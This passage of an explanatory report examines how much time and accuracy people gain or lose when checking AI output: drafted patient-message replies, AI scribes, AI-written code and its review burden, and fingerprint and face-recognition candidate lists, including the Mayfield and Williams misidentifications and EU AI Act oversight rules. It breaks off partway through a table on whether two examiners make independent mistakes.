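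The special training, which Seegmiller and colleagues call TADPOLE, uses pairs of better and worse replies to teach a model which to prefer. It brought the number of questions much closer to the clinicians' but raised the match score only modestly. The small models' average rose from 10% to 14% on one set of real messages and from 16% to 20% on the partly synthetic set, where the best one reached 25%.

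According to Dartmouth's release, adapting the AI can reduce editing by 26%, but in the paper that figure is the estimated saving compared with having no draft. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a commercial model, had an estimated saving of 25% without adaptation and 22% when its instructions described the themes. Better instructions therefore don't always bring the detailed content closer to a clinician's reply.

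The claim that editing can take longer than writing seems to rest on a judgement by Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the researchers. He says in the release that this may happen when a doctor has to change 75% of a draft, and guesses that changes must fall below 30% for the benefit to be substantial. The 30% figure is close to the edit rate at which the Spanish translators' gains became uncertain, but nobody has tested it on replies to patients. Burdick also says doctors he works with report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages.

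### Time in live use

At the Dutch hospital, Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues used the records system's logs to directly time 919 replies by 100 clinicians in 14 specialties between March and June 2024. The times below are medians in seconds, so the first two don't add up to the total.

| How the clinician replied | Replies | Before starting the reply | Writing or editing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
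| From an empty reply | 390 | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| From the draft, keeping at least a tenth of it | 227 | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| From the draft, keeping less than a tenth | 302 | 54 | 100 | 171 |

Clinicians who kept a useful part of the draft spent 14 seconds less writing than those who started from nothing, but 19 seconds more reading beforehand. The four-second difference in total time could easily be due to chance. Replies based on a draft were also longer, with a median of 54 words compared with 34, so clinicians produced more text in about the same time. The study doesn't show whether the longer replies left patients better informed.

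Discarding a draft appears to add more time than keeping one saves. When clinicians opened a draft and then replaced nearly all of it, their replies took 14 seconds longer than the average reply written from scratch. Replies that kept the draft took 4 seconds less than that average. If the drafts caused both differences, clinicians would have to keep 14 ÷ (14 + 4), or 78%, of the drafts they opened to break even, but they kept 43%. This is only a rough illustration, because clinicians chose when to use a draft, sometimes perhaps by clicking the wrong button, and the discarded drafts may have been for harder messages.

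A larger study in New York found a small time saving. Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, analysed the logs of 75 healthcare workers over about ten months. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports median response times of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without. But staff used only 19.4% of the drafts, and the system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that never received a reply.

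Reading unused drafts can easily cancel out a saving of 24 seconds per reply. Out of 100 messages with drafts, about 20 would get a reply, and if staff used the draft for a fifth of those, they would save 96 seconds across four replies. Spending one second on each of the 96 unused drafts would erase that saving. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reading a message and its draft takes 135% longer than reading the message alone, though they couldn't tell how often staff read the drafts they didn't use.

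Other live studies had similar results. In their review of 23 studies, Hu and colleagues found that average use of the drafts was no higher than 20% in early pilots, and they found no strong evidence that the drafts saved time. The best-designed of these studies, by Tai-Seale and colleagues, randomly assigned doctors to receive the drafts immediately or later and followed a separate control group. Doctors with the drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply, and sent longer replies. In another pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with few or no changes. In *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and also found low uptake, inconsistent time savings and a nearly universal need for edits.

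Because the drafts save so little time, even a rare mistake can outweigh the benefit. If they saved 24 seconds per reply, as they did for New York staff, a thousand replies would save six hours and 40 minutes. If the drafts also led to one extra error that staff missed in those thousand replies, they would be worth using only if putting it right took less time than that. With the Dutch saving of four seconds, the limit would be 67 minutes. Correcting a misspelt drug name that the pharmacist notices might take less, but dealing with the consequences of a delay in treating ketoacidosis would take far longer. None of the studies Hu and colleagues reviewed involved the patients who received AI-drafted replies in the pilots, so the number of extra errors is unknown.

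### Less effort without less time

Clinicians often say that the drafts help even when the logs show no time saved. Hu and colleagues describe an early pilot with 162 clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology. Reading and writing times didn't change, but the clinicians reported significantly less mental workload and exhaustion afterwards. In a survey from another pilot, 72% said the drafts could reduce mental load, while 41% thought they could reduce time in the inbox.

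A draft may make it easier to start a reply. A tired clinician answering a worried or angry patient may welcome a polite opening, even if she rewrites the medical part. Tai-Seale and colleagues' examples fit this explanation, since doctors kept the pleasantries and substantially changed the rest. Making replies easier to start would help clinicians, especially those who answer messages in the evening.

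The survey results are less reliable than the timings. The 162-clinician pilot had no control group, and fewer than half of the clinicians completed both the before and after surveys. Clinicians also used the drafts for only about a fifth of their replies, so expecting help may have improved their survey answers as much as the drafts did.

Some of the relief may also come from checking less carefully. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed most of the errors while reporting less mental workload, and the pilot studies didn't measure how many errors went unnoticed.

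### Drafts based on more of the record

Some of the editing in these pilots may reflect how little information the model had about the patient. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses Generated by Epic* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's drafts with those of two systems at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. In both Mayo systems, one AI model searches the hospital's records and its radiotherapy database for relevant facts, and another writes the reply. Six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system wrote each one, and could consult the patients' records as they would in practice.

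The clinicians judged that about 70% of the Mayo drafts needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. Epic's drafts became less complete as the messages became more difficult, while the completeness of the Mayo drafts hardly changed. The systems also used different models and instructions, so access to the record may explain only part of the gap. The researchers had left out messages that depended on attached images or on earlier conversations the models couldn't see.

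Cao and colleagues didn't measure editing time, and they point out that clinicians may still have to verify the facts and recommendations in a draft that needs no changes. For example, if a draft mentions a blood test, the clinician has to look up the result. The clinicians who rated the drafts also agreed least about correctness, which matters most for safety. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.25 for correctness and 0.61 for empathy.

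### AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The clinician who checks the note was in the room, so she should find it easier to correct than a drafted reply to a message she has just opened. She can recognise a wrong dose without looking it up, and if the note leaves out the patient's chest pain, she may notice because she remembers discussing it.

Randomised trials published in 2025 suggest that this advantage doesn't guarantee a large time saving. Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 doctors at UCLA Health to one of two commercial scribes or to their usual method. Doctors with a scribe called Nabla reduced their time on notes by about 10% compared with the control group. For those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The doctors used the scribes in only about three visits in ten, which limited the possible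 saving. They also reported occasional inaccuracies that mattered clinically. In a smaller trial of 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin, Afshar and colleagues found that a scribe reduced both exhaustion and documentation time.

These results are somewhat better than those for drafted replies, but the reason may be the length of the text rather than the clinician's memory of the conversation. A clinical note is usually much longer than a 34-word message, so a scribe can save more typing. Memory is also an imperfect check, because it fades if the clinician leaves the notes until the evening, and a fluent draft could alter it, much as some of the pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. A direct test would be to give the same notes, with planted errors, to the clinicians who held the consultations and to colleagues who hadn't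 heard them, then compare how long each group took to check the notes and which errors they missed.

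## Checking and repairing AI-written software

Programmers can leave part of the checking to a computer, which a clinician reading a drafted reply can't do. They write automated tests, which run the code and compare its results with the right answers. Programmers can find some errors this way with almost no effort, but they can find others only by understanding how the whole program should work.

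### What tests catch and miss

Suppose a library charges 20p for each day a book is late, up to a maximum of £5. A developer asks an AI for the code and writes three tests, which check that the charge is nothing for a book returned on time, 60p for one three days late, and £5 for one a hundred days late. The computer runs the tests in under a second and can repeat them after every change. If the AI left out the maximum, the third test fails, and the developer knows what is wrong before reading the code. In Lijo's model, tests like these shorten the average time it takes to find an error, which can reduce both checking time and the number of errors that escape detection.

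Tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. If children should pay no fines but nobody wrote a test for a child's account, code that fines children will pass. Passing also doesn't show whether the code duplicates other code in the program or will be hard to change later. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), by the early 2010s software teams relied on automated checks to catch simple mistakes and code that wouldn't build, while people judged the design, the clarity of the code and its effects on the rest of the program.

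METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has measured how much passing tests leave unchecked. For its *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Nearly all of these had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of real programming problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years earlier. They did not know which changes were written by AI and which by humans.

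The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes and roughly a third to a half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. After adjusting for how strict the maintainers were with human work, METR estimates that about half of the passing AI changes would not have been good enough to accept. Some of the rejected AI changes had untidy code, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not solve the original problem, even though all had passed the tests.

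The AI systems had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. Projects also accept a larger share of AI-written changes in practice. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 changes made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Developers choose which changes to submit and can revise them after comments, so part of the gap probably comes from correction work that the acceptance rate doesn't measure.

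Specialist knowledge can matter even when a computer can test the numerical output. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites a case in which a physicist supervising an AI found a physically invalid calculation in code that had passed its numerical tests.

### A trial of early-2025 tools

The best-known measurement of how AI affects programming time is a randomised trial by METR. It tested tools from early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the developers finished most of the work by March 2025, so its results don't show how fast people work with today's much stronger systems.

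Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues, or tasks the project needed done, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned whether AI was allowed on each issue. When it was, developers could choose how much to use it.

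The developers completed 246 issues, which took two hours each on average. Issues took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The developers forecast fairly well which issues would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They misjudged only the effect of AI. Someone who believes a tool is saving time has no reason to put it aside and start over. Some translators in DivEMT made the opposite mistake, thinking that editing slowed them down when it sped them up.

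### Where the developers' time went

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, all said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One developer spent at least an hour trying to use AI to solve an issue, then discarded all the changes and wrote the code himself.

Becker and colleagues also labelled screen recordings by what the developers were doing. In the 44 usable recordings with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. For an issue that would take 100 minutes without AI, and therefore 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and about 5 of waiting. The other 103 would go on giving instructions, coding, testing and everything else.

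On this rough calculation, checking took only a modest amount of time, but the AI didn't save enough time elsewhere to make up for it. Total checking time was probably higher than 11 minutes, because the researchers counted testing and debugging separately.

The developers' expertise helps explain why AI saved so little time. They tended to lose more time on the kinds of issues they knew well. Someone who knows what to write can do it quickly from scratch, so a draft saves less time but takes just as long to read. The AI also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer explained that the program needed a particular line to keep working with older data, but the model lacked this information. Developers found AI more useful for unfamiliar work. One who was new to a programming tool thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI.

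The developers may have valued saving effort as well as time. After the study, 69% of them kept using Cursor, and some said that working with AI felt easier. Many clinicians said the same about drafted replies.

### What the trial says about single tasks

Lijo re-analysed the trial's public data and found that the same 246 issues show a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how it is averaged. The 19% that Becker and colleagues report is an average of percentage changes, so a half-hour issue counts as much as a four-hour one. The 24% compares total hours, which gives long issues more weight and is more useful to an employer paying by the hour. Times varied more when AI was allowed, and a few very slow issues raise the total more than they raise the typical percentage.

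Both figures adjust for forecast completion time, which happened to be longer for the issues assigned to AI. Without that adjustment, total hours were 34% higher with AI.

The study had only 16 developers, which also makes the result less certain. Lijo's method for small groups gives a range from 0.2% faster to 41.6% slower, which just includes no effect, so the evidence for a slowdown is borderline. The evidence against the 24% saving that the developers expected is much stronger, because that saving lies far outside the range on either method.

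The trial can't show which issues AI helped with, because nobody did the same issue both with and without it. Suppose two issues would take 60 and 120 minutes without AI, and two comparable issues take 70 and 130 minutes with it. AI may have added ten minutes to each, or it may have lengthened the shorter one from 60 minutes to 130 and shortened the longer one from 120 to 70. The averages are the same either way, but in the second case AI helped on half the issues. Lijo calculates that, in the METR data, AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the issues. A developer with a poor draft therefore can't use the 19% figure to decide whether to discard it.

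### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the original trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
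| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer results are consistent with no effect, and METR considers them unreliable because some developers and tasks are missing from the data. Some developers wouldn't take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The experiment therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would probably have saved the most time. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

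Developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the long ones, the finished tasks would make work without AI look faster than it was. Measuring how long a task took had also become harder, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of steps on its own) worked on the first task.

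METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models speed developers up materially, and that this kind of trial is no longer reliable. A speedup is plausible, since all the main biases would hide a benefit, but the follow-up gives very little idea of its size. Company records cover far more people over longer periods, but they lack random assignment.

### How the cost moves to the reviewer

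The developer who asks an AI for code is the first person to check it. In most companies, a colleague then reviews it. The developer submits the change as a pull request, a proposal to add it to the shared program, and the colleague comments on it, asks for corrections or approves it. After approval, the team can merge the change into the program.

AI can speed up writing code without speeding up reviewing it. Suppose a code change takes its author 100 minutes to write and a colleague 20 minutes to review. If AI halves the writing time, the author produces two changes in the same 100 minutes, and the colleague needs 40 minutes to review them. Each change takes 70 minutes of the team's time instead of 120, so the team still gains if the reviewer has the extra 20 minutes. If she doesn't, she has to rush, let the changes wait or approve some without reading them properly.

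Authors can also save time by leaving their own checking to the reviewer. If an author skips ten minutes of checking and the reviewer has to spend an extra fifteen as a result, the team loses five minutes, but a measure that counts only the author's output will show a gain.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces this process at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

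| | Earlier in the study | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level, but not all of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues' main estimate was 1.46 times, after comparing developers with their own earlier work and allowing for changes that affected everyone. The rise was 44% in newer parts of the company's code but only 12% in the oldest, where it could be due to chance. This fits the METR trial, in which developers worked on large, mature projects.

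The company had also hired more developers, so total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled.

The percentages in the table understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, roughly a ninefold increase. The number with a written comment rose from about 39 to 65, so people carefully reviewed more pull requests than before, but far fewer than the volume of code would have needed.

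A reviewer who approves code without comment may still have checked it, since good code may need no comment. But the pull requests had become larger, and reviewers had twice as many to get through. When people did review a change that the company had labelled as AI-written, it took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging than other changes of the same size, and it received about 9% more comments. The extra time includes waiting in a queue, so reviewers didn't necessarily spend 20% longer working on each change.

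Open-source projects report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 developers, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of pull requests by AI agents in popular projects had no recorded review, although maintainers may have read some of them without commenting. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that projects accepted AI-assisted changes faster and with less scrutiny from contributors with little stake in the code than from core members. This is surprising, because one would expect newcomers' work to need the closest reading.

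People don't always review AI-written code less often. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and that the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it.

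When AI reviews code, developers still check its comments. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they checked whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers with AI help found more minor problems but not a greater number of serious ones.

### What happens to the code afterwards

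If reviewers at the company were letting more errors through, developers might have had to revert (undo) more merged changes. He and colleagues found that reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests by the end of the study. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

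These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they may not show a slower one. A revert happens only after someone notices a fault and decides to undo the whole change instead of repairing it. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests of all kinds. The researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new code.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, summarises less favourable data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual developers produced more, but review time, bugs per developer and service failures per pull request all grew several times faster than their output. Faros AI sells tools for measuring software teams, so it has a commercial interest in these figures, and they can't show whether AI caused the increases. However, they include failures in use, which the revert figures leave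 out.

Developers may also have to rewrite or delete code that passed review, which is usually called churn. Research by Popescu and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found more churn in code written by AI agents than in human code. Churn is only a rough measure of wasted work, because developers also rewrite sound code when their plans change, and some delete prototypes they never meant to keep. In another study cited by He and colleagues, Borg and colleagues tested the later effort directly by having developers extend code that others had written with AI. They found no sign that this code was harder to work with. It is still unclear whether AI-written code takes more work to maintain.

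Security flaws are harder to detect with any of these measures. Suppose an AI writes a web page that shows customers their invoices but doesn't check that each invoice belongs to the person requesting it. The tests pass because each customer sees the right invoice, but anyone who changes the invoice number in the page's address can read another customer's. The reviewer has to notice that the check is missing, an omission like the postponed audit in the secretary's minutes. Nothing appears to be broken until someone exploits the flaw, so nobody reverts the change.

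Neither METR's trial nor the study by He and colleagues counted flaws of this kind, so they can't show whether the time saved is worth the risk. Suppose AI saves an hour on each change but lets through one extra serious flaw in every thousand changes. It then saves time overall only if dealing with that flaw takes less than a thousand hours. A flaw found before release might take an afternoon to fix, while a leak of customers' records could take a company far more than a thousand hours to deal with.

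Tests can help with security once someone has thought of a possible attack. For example, a developer can write a test that tries to open another customer's invoice and fails if the page appears. The test then runs automatically after every change. But a reviewer with twice as many pull requests to read has less time to think of attacks to test for.

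## Confirming fingerprint and face matches

Police forces and passport offices use software to search for a fingerprint or a face among millions of stored records. The software returns a short list of the closest matches, known as candidates, and an examiner decides whether one of them is the right person. Examiners can't discard a bad list and start again by hand, as a translator or a programmer can with a bad draft, because the database is too large to search by eye.

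### What the examiner receives

A fingerprint left at a crime scene, or latent print, is often smudged and incomplete. An examiner marks the features that are clear enough to use, such as places where a ridge ends or splits in two. An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) compares these features with the prints on file, scores each stored print for similarity and lists the 10 or 20 with the highest scores. Face-recognition software does much the same with a photo. The FBI's *Statement on Brandon Mayfield Case* describes how the search produces a short list and a trained examiner determines whether any print on it matches.

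In 2004 the FBI's system held the prints of more than 47 million people. Comparing one latent print with all ten fingers of each person, at a minute per finger, would take an examiner nearly 4,000 years of full-time work. The examiner therefore can't start over and search by hand, but can confirm a candidate from the system's list, reject the whole list, or leave the question open and look for other evidence.

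Confirming the wrong person, a commission error, can put an innocent person in jail. Rejecting the right person may let a culprit go free, and nobody is likely to notice, because most searches find no match.

Large databases make the examiner's decision harder. Suppose one person in ten million has a print similar enough to a particular latent print to fool an examiner. A suspect detectives found by other means is very unlikely to have such a print. But a database of 47 million people would contain about five such people, and a good search program would put all five near the top of the list.

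### Changing the order of the candidates

Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, tested whether a candidate's position in a list of possible matches affects the examiner's decision. The details are in an earlier technical report, Dror and Wertheim (2011), *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*. Twenty-three qualified examiners each received 160 latent prints of medium or low quality, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidates. They made 55,200 comparisons, believing this was ordinary casework.

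About half the lists contained the matching print. The researchers put it first, near the top, near the bottom or last, and gave different examiners different versions of the same list. Examiners had to judge every candidate, even after finding a match.

Examiners failed to identify 502 of the 1,832 matching prints, or 27%. They missed 26% when the match came first, 28% when it was near the top, 31% when it was near the bottom and 26% when it came last. These differences could easily be due to chance. But examiners spent significantly longer on the matching print when it came first than when the same print appeared lower down.

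Quick comparisons were more often wrong. Position mattered only in these comparisons, where examiners were more likely to miss a match if it was not at the top. The abstract of the 2012 paper omits this qualification and reports only that position affected missed matches. Haste may not have caused the errors, since examiners may have spent little time on prints that were too poor to identify.

False matches were rare, with 49 in the experiment, and most were in the first two places on the list. In 37 cases the examiner had recorded two or more matches on one list, which can't be correct, so these were probably wrong clicks. The other 12 were also mostly near the top. Dror and Wertheim argue that position must be part of the cause, because examiners sometimes chose a wrong print when the right one was further down. But they don't report shuffling the non-matching prints in this experiment,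 so those at the top may also have looked most like the latent print. On the 20-candidate lists, examiners made four false matches when the right print was present, and all four were among the probable wrong clicks.

Two further experiments in the report had mixed results. In one, examiners missed more matches when the researchers shuffled the list than when they kept the software's order. The ranking therefore seems to help examiners as well as bias them, and hiding it could make them miss more matches. In the other, the position of the match had no overall effect on missed matches or the time examiners took.

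These results are better evidence about attention than about how often examiners accuse the wrong person. The prints in the first experiment came from a database of just over 3,000 people, which would contain few close lookalikes. An examiner working from a national database would face many more.

### Choosing from a list of faces

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested a similar task with real Australian passport photos. Passport officers use face recognition to find applicants who already hold a passport under another name. The software compared each applicant's photo with more than a million others and returned the eight most similar faces. The researchers added an earlier photo of the applicant to half the lists and put the faces in random order. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was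 not among the eight.

| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public, untrained | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who rejected every list would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport officers, but would have caught no fraud. The officers normally checked about 60 such lists a day. Their scores were unrelated to how long they had worked at the passport office, and individual scores for officers and examiners ranged from 20% to 85%.

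The specialists missed the applicant about as often as everyone else, but scored better because they chose the wrong face less often. With only seven specialists, the study can't show whether their training improved their scores or whether people with a talent for faces had ended up in the job.

Participants had 18 seconds per list, but lack of time doesn't explain the low scores. In an earlier experiment without that limit, students were right on 45% of the lists for adults and 39% of those for children, whose faces change faster. Comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult even without a list of lookalikes. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photos with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else.

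In a separate test on police photos, the software in the 2015 study put the right person among its top eight candidates about 90% of the time. If a reviewer then chooses correctly half the time, the software and reviewer together find the right person in only about 45% of searches. More accurate software would raise the 90% figure, but it would also find closer lookalikes whenever the right person isn't in the database.

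Fraud is rarer in real passport checks than in the experiment. White and colleagues cite an estimate of one fraudulent application in 400. If officers made errors on half of all lists at work, they would wrongly flag about 200 honest applicants in every 400 applications and have only an even chance of catching the one fraudulent applicant. They would soon have to become more reluctant to pick anyone, and would then miss more real matches.

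Because the faces were in random order and had no scores, these errors came from the difficulty of the task rather than from deference to a ranking. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) tested deference directly. Participants compared a culprit's face with candidates' faces, and the researchers randomly assigned each candidate a confidence score or background details. Participants tended to see the candidate with the high score, or with details that suggested guilt, as most similar to the culprit. The searches were simulated, so the study doesn't show how trained examiners respond to a current commercial system.

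### The Mayfield error

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a latent print on a bag of detonators and sent images of it to the FBI. Eight days after the bombings, the FBI Laboratory identified it as the print of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The FBI put him under surveillance and arrested him on 6 May. He spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2006) examines how this happened.

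The search put Mayfield fourth on a list of 20, according to the chapter *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* in the report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. His prints were on file because he had been arrested as a teenager, on a charge that was later dismissed. The examiner decided that Mayfield's print matched and, following the laboratory's usual practice, didn't compare the remaining candidates. At that point, all the examiner knew about Mayfield was an FBI number and which finger the print came from.

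The two men's fingerprints were unusually alike. Another chapter by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, found up to ten features in similar positions on both. But the examiner had charted 15 points of agreement between the latent print and Mayfield's, and the other five turned out not to exist on Daoud's finger. The examiner had mistaken blurred areas of the latent print for real features after seeing something similar in Mayfield's.

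The record of the search shows this reasoning. The examiner marked seven features of the latent print for the computer before the search, when he had not yet seen Mayfield's print. After the search he changed the type or position of five of them, four of which had been correct, and each change made the latent print look more like Mayfield's.

The examiners also had to explain away differences between the prints. The upper left part of the latent print didn't match Mayfield's at all, and they decided that it came from a separate touch. Under the laboratory's rule, a single difference without a valid explanation should have ruled out a match. The Inspector General concluded that each explanation was plausible, but that together they required too much rationalising.

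### Why later examiners agreed

The laboratory required another examiner to verify every identification. A unit chief gave the job to a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, who waited for Mayfield's original ink prints before agreeing. The unit chief also looked at the prints and agreed, but he didn't do a full examination and later admitted that his respect for his two colleagues had biased him. At least two other examiners looked informally and noticed differences, but neither had time for a full comparison, and at most one of them mentioned his concerns in passing.

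In April the Spanish laboratory reported that its comparison was negative. The FBI Laboratory told colleagues that it was "absolutely confident" without first finding out why the Spanish disagreed. By then its examiners knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody case. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General concluded that his religion played no part in the original identification, but that these facts probably made the examiners slower to reconsider it.

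Finally, a court appointed an outside expert to examine the print for Mayfield's defence, and he agreed with the FBI too. He later said that eight matching features had moved him "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", because he had never heard of two people sharing so many.

A panel of fingerprint experts convened by the FBI said the later examiners agreed because they knew the first examiner's conclusion. The Inspector General was more cautious, because the retired examiner had declined an interview and left no notes explaining his reasoning, and the outside expert had no colleagues at the laboratory to please. The prints were also similar enough that a careful examiner working alone might have made the same mistake.

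One member of the panel had spent 14 years on a board that investigated wrong identifications. He recalled 25 to 30 of them and said that all but one involved a candidate from a computer search. One person's recollection doesn't show how often searches lead to errors, but his is what we would expect if large databases supply convincing lookalikes.

The examiners could also have reported the comparison as inconclusive, but at the time the laboratory rarely did so when both prints were clear enough to compare. An examiner who could neither confirm nor exclude a candidate usually called the latent print worthless. In a terrorism case, this practice could push an examiner towards declaring a doubtful match, because the alternative was to tell investigators nothing about a possible suspect. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General recommended using the "inconclusive" result so that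 investigators could decide whether to look for other evidence.

### A wrongful arrest after a face search

Detroit police had a clear warning that they needed other evidence before arresting Robert Williams. Kashmir Hill describes the case in a New York Times article, *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020). In October 2018 a man stole several watches from a Detroit shop. Some months later, a state police examiner used a still from the shop's security video to search 49 million photos. The results included Williams's driving licence photo, which she sent to Detroit police in a document that described it as an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest.

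Detectives put the photo in a set of six and showed the set to a security contractor for the shop, who picked out Williams. She had not witnessed the theft, only watched the video. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

The contractor's choice added almost no evidence to the software's match. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so someone comparing six faces with the same video was likely to choose him whether or not he was the thief. An eyewitness who had seen the thief in the shop could at least have compared the faces with a separate memory.

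Police could have asked Williams where he had been, checked his phone's location or looked for the thief's clothes. Williams had also posted a video online around the time of the theft, filmed while he was driving home from work, which he found later. When detectives showed him the stills after his arrest, he held one beside his face to show that it was someone else. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks after the arrest.

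In a 2024 settlement, Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone based solely on a face-recognition result, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. They now need independent evidence linking the person to the crime. Police can use the search to find suspects, but its result doesn't count as confirmation.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law instead requires a second person. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

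The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their faces or other physical characteristics with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The definition covers searching a database for a face from security footage, but not checking that a traveller matches her own passport, because the Act excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity.

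The requirement for two people has a broad exception. It does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do the most damage in these settings, so the rule's protection will depend partly on how often legislators use the exception.

The rule is not yet in force. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For biometric identification, the new date is 2 December 2027.

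### Whether two checks are independent

A second check, like a second reading of a mammogram, helps less when the two people tend to make the same mistakes. In the hypothetical figures below, each examiner working alone would wrongly confirm 2% of non-matching candidates.

| How the mistakes arise | Wrong candidates that both confirm |
|---|---|
| Each examiner's mistakes fall at random | 0.04% |
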